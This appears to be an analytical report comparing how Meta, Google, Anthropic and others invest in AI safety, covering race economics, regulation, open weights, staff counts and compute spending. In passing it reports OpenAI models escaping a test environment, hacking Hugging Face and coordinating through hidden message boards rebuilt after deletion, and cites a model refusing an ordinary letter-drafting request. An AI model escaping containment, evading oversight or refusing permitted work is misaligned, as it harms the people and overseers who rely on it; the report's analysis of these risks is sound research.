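Two leaders in the same market can face different choices if they disagree about the risk. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows this with a simple calculation. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that works, D the damage if the winner loses control of it, and q the chance of that happening. If the other side has stopped, going ahead alone is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D. A leader will prefer to stop as well if

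*q > W / (W + D)*

If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the cut-off is a 10 percent risk of losing control. A leader who puts the risk at 15 percent will stop if the rival does, while one who puts it at 1 percent will race regardless. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more, while Hassabis has called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign it.

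A founder's beliefs about AI risk can evidently survive a sale to an advertising company, at least for a while. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, three years before Google bought the company. As part of the purchase, Google agreed to create a safety and ethics board (NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*). TIME reports that Legg still raised the dangers with job applicants years later. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, says that talking to him made her worry about her children's future.

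Several of Anthropic's founders came to their views through technical research. By 2016 Amodei had published work with two future co-founders, with Chris Olah on accidents in AI systems and with Jack Clark on systems that pursue badly specified goals. Musk has treated AI more as a public danger that needs rules. He said in 2024 that he had advocated regulating it for over 20 years, as with any technology that might put the public at risk. Zuckerberg argues from Meta's products. He expects customers to reject agents that don't do what they ask, and he expects ordinary safeguards to be enough.

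The contrast between Zuckerberg and DeepMind's founders could explain why two advertising companies have treated safety differently. But Musk's record weakens this explanation. He has warned about AI for longer than almost any other chief executive, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Leaders who fear AI may decide that the best protection is to win the race themselves, and so spend money on speed instead of safety.

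### Legal duties that apply to both groups

Companies can abandon a promise more easily than a legal duty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term. It also notes that a company may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more tests. A law that requires every company to run the tests removes most of that disadvantage.

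The main laws on frontier models make no exception for companies whose main business is not AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend largely on how much computing power a company used for training. Developers of models subject to these duties must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

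California's law is stricter with diversified companies in one respect. It counts a developer as large if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue, from any source, in the previous year. A small AI team inside Meta would qualify because of Meta's advertising revenue, while an independent laboratory with the same model and little revenue would not be subject to the fuller duties.

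Fines also affect the two groups differently. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For Meta, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion, regardless of how much of that revenue came from AI. The larger possible fine raises L, the loss the company expects to bear in the spending rule used earlier. California's maximum fine is much smaller, at $1 million per violation, or about three minutes of Meta's revenue.

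The best sign that law matters more than the core business comes from China. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave almost identical advice to Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. None of the three had published a safety framework, and the institute thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. Alibaba Cloud belongs to a retailer, DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund and Z.ai depends on selling AI, but the same government regulates all three. In the West, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Law isn't always enough, though, since Mistral, which is based in Europe, still had no full framework.

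Laws like these narrow the gap mainly by raising the minimum. They bring a company with no framework closer to one with a good framework, but they don't set how much either must spend on alignment research. The institute also found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits and truly independent audits, so two companies can meet the same duty with very different amounts of work.

Companies' positions on proposed AI laws do not divide neatly by core business. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that never became law. Musk, the head of xAI, supported it. Anthropic's Amodei raised objections, but after legislators softened the bill he wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". A year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules on AI,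 and Anthropic did not. OpenAI thus sided with the diversified companies both times. But Google and Meta never disagreed with each other, and the only support for SB 1047 among these companies came from the heads of Anthropic and xAI, both AI-first laboratories at the time, so the core business may still matter.

A leader may support a law without fearing the technology. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Harris School article that common rules reduce the pressure on each company to keep up with its rivals. A company may want such rules because they let it spend more on safety without falling behind, or only because they slow its rivals down.

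### How the core business can still matter

The core business may determine how hard a company races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it would help determine e, which measures how bad it is for a company if a rival wins. Alphabet has to worry about chatbots replacing search, so it would suffer badly if a rival won. An AI-first laboratory could lose its whole business. Apple can buy a model from several suppliers and keep selling phones, and it has mostly stayed out of the race. If so, competition and the core business overlap as explanations, because part of the pressure to compete comes from what the company sells.

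Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* offers a way to put numbers on this. In their model, a firm whose rival has stopped keeps developing until the yearly chance of disaster exceeds the percentage by which another year of progress would raise its profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory earns 10 a year and another year of progress would add 2, or 20 percent. It stops when the risk reaches 20 percent a year. The result for an advertising company with the same AI profit, plus 90 from advertisements, depends on what a disaster destroys and what progress improves:

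| Company | Profit at stake | Added by another year of progress | Stops when yearly risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Advertising company, if a disaster ends everything | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| The same, if a disaster ends only its AI business | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| The same, if a disaster ends everything but progress also improves advertising | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A diversified company has more reason to be careful only in the second row, where a disaster would also destroy its advertising business and better AI does little to help that business. Meta doesn't fit that row well, since it says AI is already raising its advertising revenue.

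The core business also affects a company's incentive to invest in safety and how easily outsiders can see whether it has done enough. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In this model, the supplier may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Google uses Gemini in its search engine, so it should keep more of that benefit than a laboratory that sells only to others. But CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security, warns in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that companies' internal uses of AI, such as targeting advertisements better, can be hard for outsiders to monitor.

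A company's business may also influence whom it chooses to lead its AI work, but Meta and Google, which both earn most of their money from advertising, chose differently. Meta, which wanted to catch up, brought in Alexandr Wang. Google had bought DeepMind, whose founders already worried about AI.

Leaders' concern for safety sometimes influences which business they choose. Anthropic's founders already cared about safety when they decided to build a company that sells models. If people like them tend to start AI-first laboratories rather than join advertising companies, those laboratories will invest more in safety on average even if selling models has no effect on safety. A simple comparison would then make the business appear to cause a difference that came from the founders' beliefs.

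### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easiest to tell apart when one of these conditions changes and the others stay much the same.

| Explanation | Safety investment should change when | What would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A rival catches up or falls back | Google DeepMind and Anthropic both cut safety work as a competitor closes in, under the same leaders and laws |
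| Leaders' beliefs | Someone else takes control, or a leader's view of the risk changes | A company's safety budget rises or falls soon after a new chief executive arrives, while its products and rivals stay the same |
| Law | A duty takes effect, or companies face different national rules | The least careful companies improve just before a deadline, while the most careful hardly change |
| Core business | The company starts to earn its money in a different way | Meta invests more as business customers bring in more of its revenue, though Zuckerberg's view of the risk stays the same |

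Meta could provide the last of these tests if its sales to businesses grow as planned from 2027. With time, SpaceX's purchase of xAI may become another test. xAI's safety work should stay much as it was under Musk if leaders matter most, but gradually become more like that of other diversified companies if the core business does.

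## The case that wide access is itself a safety measure

Mark Zuckerberg thinks the main danger is that a few companies, a government or an AI system itself will control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people discuss. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, he disputes the view that AI is safer when its developers do more alignment research, run more tests and hold a model back if the tests go badly. Most observers hold that view, and would say that Meta had become safer if it spent more on alignment as its sales to businesses grew.

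On this view, alignment papers and pause rules are the wrong way to measure a company's investment in safety. Suppose one laboratory publishes a hundred alignment papers but keeps its best model to itself, while another publishes none and gives its best model to everyone. The first would rank higher by the usual measures, but Zuckerberg would favour the second, because he calls laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves "the most dangerous scenario".

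He also thinks delay can be dangerous, though the usual comparison would count it as safety investment. He writes that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk, but he accepts that taking longer may be safer when American laboratories are well ahead. He doesn't treat every delay as harmful, and in September he cited Meta's own delay of Muse as responsible conduct.

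### One system and many values

Zuckerberg's first premise is that people want different things. He argues that a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and so could never be good for everyone. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta would instead align each personal agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits.

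Conflicts between people's values make it hard to align AI with a single set of values, but much alignment research is about making a model reliably pursue whatever goals people give it. That matters as much for a billion personal agents as for one central system. People who disagree about school tests can still agree that an agent shouldn't deceive its user or break into other people's computers. The limits that Zuckerberg accepts also depend on some shared values. An agent that served every user's goals would help a user poison someone, so someone at Meta has to decide what it will refuse.

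He adds that people won't adopt agents they don't trust. If billions of people use and scrutinise them, he argues, Meta will have solved alignment. That follows only if users can see the faults that matter. They can tell whether an agent ordered the right groceries, but not what it would do in a rare situation none of them has met. Muse grew quickly despite early reports of security flaws, so wide adoption is poor evidence of safety.

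Zuckerberg has a stronger argument about what alignment research leaves out. A model that did exactly what its developer wanted would be well aligned, but it could still help that developer dominate everyone else. Dario Amodei shares part of this fear in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. A count of alignment papers doesn't measure work on that danger, but it is still a fair measure of work on other dangers.

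### Equal strength as protection

The second premise is that many competing systems protect people better than one controlled system. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now. He expects the same in business and computer security, where rivals with equal tools would keep each other in check.

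A courtroom is a favourable example because the two sides take turns and a judge enforces the rules. Equal strength protects people less when an attacker can do great damage before anyone responds. Let n be the number of people with access to a capable model, m the share of them who try to cause serious harm in a year, and b the share of attempts that defenders stop. Then

*successful attacks a year = n × m × (1 − b)*

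Wide access raises n. Its supporters expect it to also raise b, because more people can find and repair weaknesses. The table uses invented numbers. Ten million people have access, and in the first three rows one in a million of them attempts an attack each year.

| Attack | Attempts a year | Share stopped | Damage from each success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On software | 10 | 99% | $1 billion | $100 million |
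| With a pathogen | 10 | 99% | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| With a pathogen, better defence | 10 | 99.999% | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| With a pathogen, fewer attackers | 0.01 | 99% | $1 trillion | $100 million |

If one kind of attack does a thousand times as much damage as another, at most a thousandth as many can succeed before it does more total harm, whether because fewer people try or because defenders stop more attempts. The argument for wide access may therefore work for software but not for biology.

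### Software

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open systems do less accidental harm because more people can examine and improve them, and said this is why open-source software has been more secure in the past (Time quotes the passage). He expected governments and large companies, which have the most computing power, to keep smaller bad actors in check. In the 2026 essay he adds that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

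Other companies make similar arguments. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that Nvidia, Mistral, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed. Its signatories warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announces a group that will develop open tools for defending software, with Mistral and Microsoft among its partners.

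Their best evidence comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI system broke into its computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and did not have to send records of the attack to an outside AI provider.

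The intruder turned out to be a pair of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, as the think tank Brookings explains. Keeping a model's weights closed evidently doesn't make it harmless. But the incident shows only that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse to help them, and Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some of their strongest models to selected defenders first. This keeps the models away from most attackers, but it also lets the company decide who counts as a defender, and a small firm may not have access when it needs help.

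The comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way. Griffin and Wagner note in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that people who download Muse Glimmer don't get everything that went into making it. They can still test it more freely than a model they can use only through Meta's service.

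For the near term, Zuckerberg himself wants laboratories to give the US government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems early. This seems sensible, since a defender has to fix every important weakness and an attacker needs to find only one. But much of the protection in this plan comes from giving defenders a head start, not from equal access.

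### Biology

Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that there are few precedents for judging the risk. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage with them, perhaps because such attacks are less profitable than cybercrime. This is the reasoning behind the last row of the table. He wants governments to restrict dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and says society should change its approach if harmful examples appear.

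Amodei expects attackers to have a large advantage. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, and his example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. If the materials are as widely available as he says, restricting them won't help much.

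They disagree partly about whether the main obstacle to making such a weapon is knowledge, which a model could supply, or materials and laboratory skill. Neither cites an experiment that settles the question. The past record offers only limited reassurance, because earlier attackers had no such model to help them. To find out, Amodei proposes mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

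In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for harmful examples is reasonable for fraud, because each case does limited damage and companies can learn from it, but the first engineered pandemic could itself be a disaster.

### Recalling a model

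Waiting is riskier still with open weights, because their developer can't take them back. Supporters of openness accept this in the open letter that Microsoft published, which says that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic still controlled the model. A similar order to Meta about Muse Spark Open could stop new downloads from Meta, but not the use of copies that people already had.

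Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the company's internal risk thresholds, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. But further training by users can remove the model's safeguards. A developer that publishes weights is therefore betting that the model will stay safe even when people modify it with methods that don't exist yet. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as a promising way to make open models safer. If dangerous knowledge were confined to one module, a developer could presumably leave that module out of the public version.

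A company can reasonably defend any single release by arguing that a model adds little risk if a better one is already public. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test on which Kimi K3, an open model from China, scored 85. An attacker who wanted an open coding model therefore had little reason to wait for Meta's. But the first company to publish a new dangerous capability can't use this defence. NVIDIA argues that closing the weights doesn't stop determined attackers either. It is true that attackers can steal closed weights or trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, but a company that hosts its model can still block abusive customers and fix the model.

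### Loss of control

Zuckerberg's answer to loss of control is to have many superintelligent agents, each working for a different person or business and competing with the others. He would also like several frontier laboratories whose models have different values. If one system went wrong, the rest could resist it.

This works only if the systems fail independently. A billion agents that run on the same model may share its faults, and so provide far less protection than a billion independent agents would. Systems can also cooperate against the people in charge of them. Newton points to reports that OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. But these agents all came from one company, so the episode doesn't show what agents from rival companies would do. More laboratories would make the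 systems more varied, but in the race model described earlier, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely.

Downloading a model also gives people little power if they lack the computers to run it. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* says it can run on two Apple M5 Ultra Mac Studio computers. Someone who owns two of these computers can run a private copy, but a company with data centres can run a great many copies.

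The most serious difficulty, which Zuckerberg himself raises, is that an AI system able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same computing power. At 100 times, a system with 2 percent of the world's computing power could do about twice as much as the other 98 percent could without the improvement. He therefore wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. By his figures, even 98 percent would not be enough unless the improvements also reached everyone else's agents quickly. He expects companies to copy each other's innovations within months, but a system that was improving itself might hide its methods or pull ahead sooner than that.

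He also writes that an AI system directing its own goals isn't inherently harmful as long as people hold more power overall. Researchers who study loss of control would want to know how people could keep that power, and alignment research is one of the main ways to find out. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute instead wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Newton notes that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government for a framework to slow development.

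### An argument that suits the company

Newton also charges that Zuckerberg's proposals match Meta's commercial interests. Faster approval of data centres would help the cloud business Meta has been exploring. Export controls on chips hold back its Chinese rivals in open models. Looser rules on training data could help Meta against writers and artists who are suing over the use of their work. Legal protection for distillation would let Meta learn from the leading laboratories' models. Newton has a possible conflict of interest himself, because his fiancé works at Anthropic.

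Zuckerberg made the same charge against his rivals in 2024, when he suggested that closed developers might warn about open models because they sell access to closed ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, went further in July 2026, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Nvidia, which supports openness, sells chips to people who run open models.

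A financial interest may explain why someone makes an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The interest matters more when readers can't test the claim and have to rely on the speaker's judgement. Other companies can try to reproduce Hugging Face's experience with refused requests, but Zuckerberg's prediction that superintelligent agents will keep each other in check can't yet be tested.

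Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei sells closed models but calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The signatories of the open letter, who want open weights, admit that nobody can recall them once they are released. OpenAI and Google also signed despite keeping their most advanced models closed, but signing required little sacrifice. These concessions suggest that openness is good for most models and that the serious dispute concerns the most capable ones.

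Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, agrees that AI should be widely distributed but doesn't trust Zuckerberg to do it, because he thinks Meta has always consolidated control. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) takes a similar position. Distrust of Zuckerberg is relevant to predicting what Meta will do, but not to deciding whether wide access makes people safer.

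### Muse Wonder and the limits of openness

Two months after the essay, Meta launched Muse Wonder, its strongest model, and kept the weights closed. This doesn't plainly contradict the essay, because Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" open models and Meta sells access to Muse Wonder. But customers depend on Meta, which can raise the price, refuse a request or withdraw the service, so selling access spreads the model's benefits more than it spreads control.

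Meta may have kept the model closed for safety. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He later spoke of "a whole different set of safety concerns", according to Tech Edition (2025). If safety is the reason, he accepts his critics' main point, that some models are too dangerous to publish. The reason may instead be money, since he also thinks even a two-month lead is very valuable. In that case Meta puts sales ahead of what he describes as the foundation of safety.

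A third possibility, which fits Zuckerberg's argument better, is that Meta could delay publishing each model by some months so that defenders have time to prepare. This would still spread control more widely than publishing nothing, and it resembles his plan to give the government early access. But it treats delay as a safety measure, which brings him closer to the laboratories he criticises. They would still disagree about how long to wait, who should decide and whether some models should never be released.

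Meta's open releases are weak evidence of safety investment. The extra safety training for Muse Spark Open counts as safety investment, though Meta hasn't said what it cost. Publishing the weights would also count if Meta did it for safety and gave up revenue, but Meta already had a newer model to sell, so it may have given up little. Meta would provide better evidence by publishing a model that was still earning it a lot of money, or by naming the capability that makes Muse Wonder unsafe to release.

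## What is known about money, staff and computing power

Meta has not said how much it spent on the extra safety training for Muse Spark Open, and other AI developers are nearly as secretive. This makes it hard to settle the dispute over whether diversified companies devote fewer resources to safety than AI-first laboratories, in total or as a share of their AI effort. The best figures come from a columnist's count of safety staff and from Anthropic's disclosures, but neither source covers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Apple.

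### Counting safety staff

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would not tell her, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, according to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It found 373 people working full time on safety, at most 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

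The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, though these people are hardly full-time staff. It also counted people working on security and on chatbots' effects on mental health, so the number working on catastrophic misuse or loss of control must be smaller. But it probably missed employees whose public profiles don't mention safety.

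OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low but declined to give better ones. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people who work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because every important team does some of this work. A Google DeepMind spokeswoman said an "extensive team" contributed to safety across the company. Both companies may be right, but they could easily have corrected the estimates. Google DeepMind, which is part of an advertising company, was no more secretive about this than OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI.

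The column gives no separate figure for Google DeepMind, which would have been the most useful one. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 people leaves 254 at the other three companies combined, so by this count Google DeepMind had at most that many. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous web page, puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind. The page gives no source for these numbers, so they shouldn't be used.

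Even less is known about the other diversified companies. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba Cloud with safety work by two teams, one attached to its Qwen models and the other responsible for Alibaba's security, but this doesn't show how many people work in them. Microsoft and Google employ people to work on "responsible AI", but that label usually covers fairness and privacy too, so a headcount for either company would be hard to compare with Anthropic's 119.

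Even an exact count of staff would be a poor guide to what they achieve. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Claude's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for the model, and that about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding. She presents both as small efforts that bring companies a great deal of praise. But the protein work won a Nobel Prize, so a small team at a rich company can evidently accomplish a lot.

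### A share of what?

The 119 safety staff made up somewhere between 2 and 6 percent of Anthropic's employees when Olson's column appeared. This range comes from estimates of the company's headcount before and after the column. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue for the later year was about $35 billion, which implies roughly 5,300 employees. The same calculation gives about 1,900 a year earlier.

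The table compares Anthropic with Google DeepMind, using the highest number of safety staff that Glass.ai's count allows for Google DeepMind. Olson puts Google DeepMind's total workforce at about 4,000.

| Safety staff compared with | Anthropic (119) | Google DeepMind (at most 254) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the AI developer | 2% to 6% | At most 6.4% |
| Employees of the whole company | 2% to 6% | At most 0.13% |
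| Each $1 billion a year spent on computing | 6.6 people | At most 2.8 people |

In the first row, Google DeepMind could be level with Anthropic or far below it. Anthropic is well ahead in the second row, but only because most of Alphabet's 190,820 employees have nothing to do with frontier models. Dividing by total headcount would make almost any diversified company look careless, so the first row is a fairer test of whether a company neglects safety when it develops AI.

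The last row divides Anthropic's safety staff by its computing bill for the first half of 2026, doubled to give a yearly rate, and Google DeepMind's safety staff by Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2025. These are different kinds of spending, and the result also depends on the date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. At that rate, Anthropic's figure falls to about 3 people per $1 billion, barely above Google DeepMind's maximum, even with the same number of safety staff.

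Such a table is not possible for Meta because there is no count of its safety staff, but there is information on how one group of them formed and later ended.

### Meta and the Virtue AI team

In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and other members of its team. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that they were to stress-test and improve Meta's safety measures. Virtue AI made tools that automatically attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and guardrails that reduce risks while the system is running. It had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, NIST. Meta did not acquire the whole company, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*.

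Meta seemed to take the appointments seriously. In an internal memo, it called keeping its AI systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" foundational, according to an Axios report quoted by People Matters. Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta Superintelligence Labs. The third, Sanmi Koyejo, was to report to Rob Fergus, who heads Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. The terms of the deal are not public.

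About four months later, Meta let the team go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

Press reports include Meta's explanation but none from Li, Song or Koyejo, so it is unclear whether the disagreement had anything to do with safety. Song had signed the AI employees' request for a framework to slow development, which Zuckerberg considers unnecessary. This could have caused friction, but the reports don't connect it with her departure.

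The episode partly supports the argument that rich companies can invest heavily in safety. Meta was able to bring in an experienced team and have two of the team's leaders report to a senior executive, but it had more difficulty keeping the team. Losing the team doesn't show that Meta's safety investment has fallen, because Meta may have hired other people since, and it hasn't said how many safety staff it employs. Virtue AI's expertise was mainly in security, which Meta needs to sell agents to businesses, so the loss may have hurt Muse more than it hurt research on loss of control.

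AI-first laboratories also lose safety staff abruptly. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the same week that David Robinson resigned. Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, said that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough".

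### Computing power

Anthropic has published the most direct measurement of safety investment by any of these companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers disclose how they divide their computing power. Aditya Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. The share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out.

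Anthropic's figures cover the week of 13 to 20 July and count alignment, model testing and interpretability as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it classed computing power that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise.

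A single week is a small sample, and the share can change without any change in safety work. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 units of computing power on safety and 94 on other research. If it then starts a training run that uses another 100 units, the safety share falls from 6 to 3 percent, although the safety researchers still have the same amount as before. Anthropic also chose the week and the categories, and it benefits from a reputation for safety. A series of weekly figures that outsiders had checked would be much better evidence.

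Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If 6 percent of that was for safety, the cost was roughly $360 million, or 4 percent of computing and infrastructure spending and 2.2 percent of revenue. This leaves out researchers' pay.

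The $360 million of computing power used for safety is a serious expense for Anthropic. The company made an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, so giving up all its safety computing would have roughly halved the loss. Using that computing power to serve customers instead might have raised revenue, because they wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7, and at that average rate the safety computing could have earned about $2.4 billion, though the extra customers might well have paid less and some of the chips may not have suited the work.

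Before it began exploring a cloud business, Meta had almost no outside customers for its chips, so using them for an hour of safety research probably cost it less than it cost Anthropic. Having another main business might therefore have made safety research cheaper for Meta, though this only helps if managers want the research done.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and said it would use 20 percent of its computing power for safety research. Within a year, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. The 20 percent was only a promise, so it doesn't show that OpenAI ever invested more than the 6 percent measured at Anthropic.

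A pledge like this can also lose most of its value if it covers only the chips a company has when it makes the promise. Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year. At that rate, a fifth of the original amount would be less than 1 percent of the total after three years.

Alphabet and Meta could easily match what Anthropic seems to spend on safety computing. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's safety computing would cost about $710 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 and about half a percent of the capital expenditure Meta expects in 2026. The comparison is loose because capital expenditure buys equipment that lasts for years. Neither Alphabet's nor Meta's accounts show whether the company spends nearly as much as Anthropic on safety computing.

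*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a method that could provide a better denominator for calculating the share of computing power spent on safety. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and three other developers use for AI research and for running their models, whether they own the chips or rent them. If Google and Meta disclosed how much of this went to safety, researchers could compare them directly with Anthropic.

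### Money in prospectuses and grants

Anthropic had to tell investors far more about its finances when it prepared to sell shares, but the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Although its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, it also said that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

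In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the public version of the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do this, so the lack of a figure for safety spending in a prospectus doesn't mean that the spending is small. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, and Sam Altman has said that its shares won't go on sale in 2026.

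Two large commitments in Anthropic's filing could be mistaken for safety spending. One, described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, is $200 million to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and society. This research may be useful, but it does not address catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

According to Mint, Anthropic issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary that it wholly owns. At the $74 listing price assumed in the filing, they were worth about $63 billion. If the subsidiary spent 1 percent of that on alignment research, it would cover most of the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety computing for a year. Until the subsidiary funds such research, the shares are an asset with a public purpose and don't count as safety investment.

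Grants to outside researchers are easier to identify because the recipient is a separate organisation. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research, is clearly safety investment. The amount is small, about the cost of four days of Anthropic's estimated safety computing, but a grant of this size may still matter a great deal to an academic group that could not otherwise afford experiments on large models.

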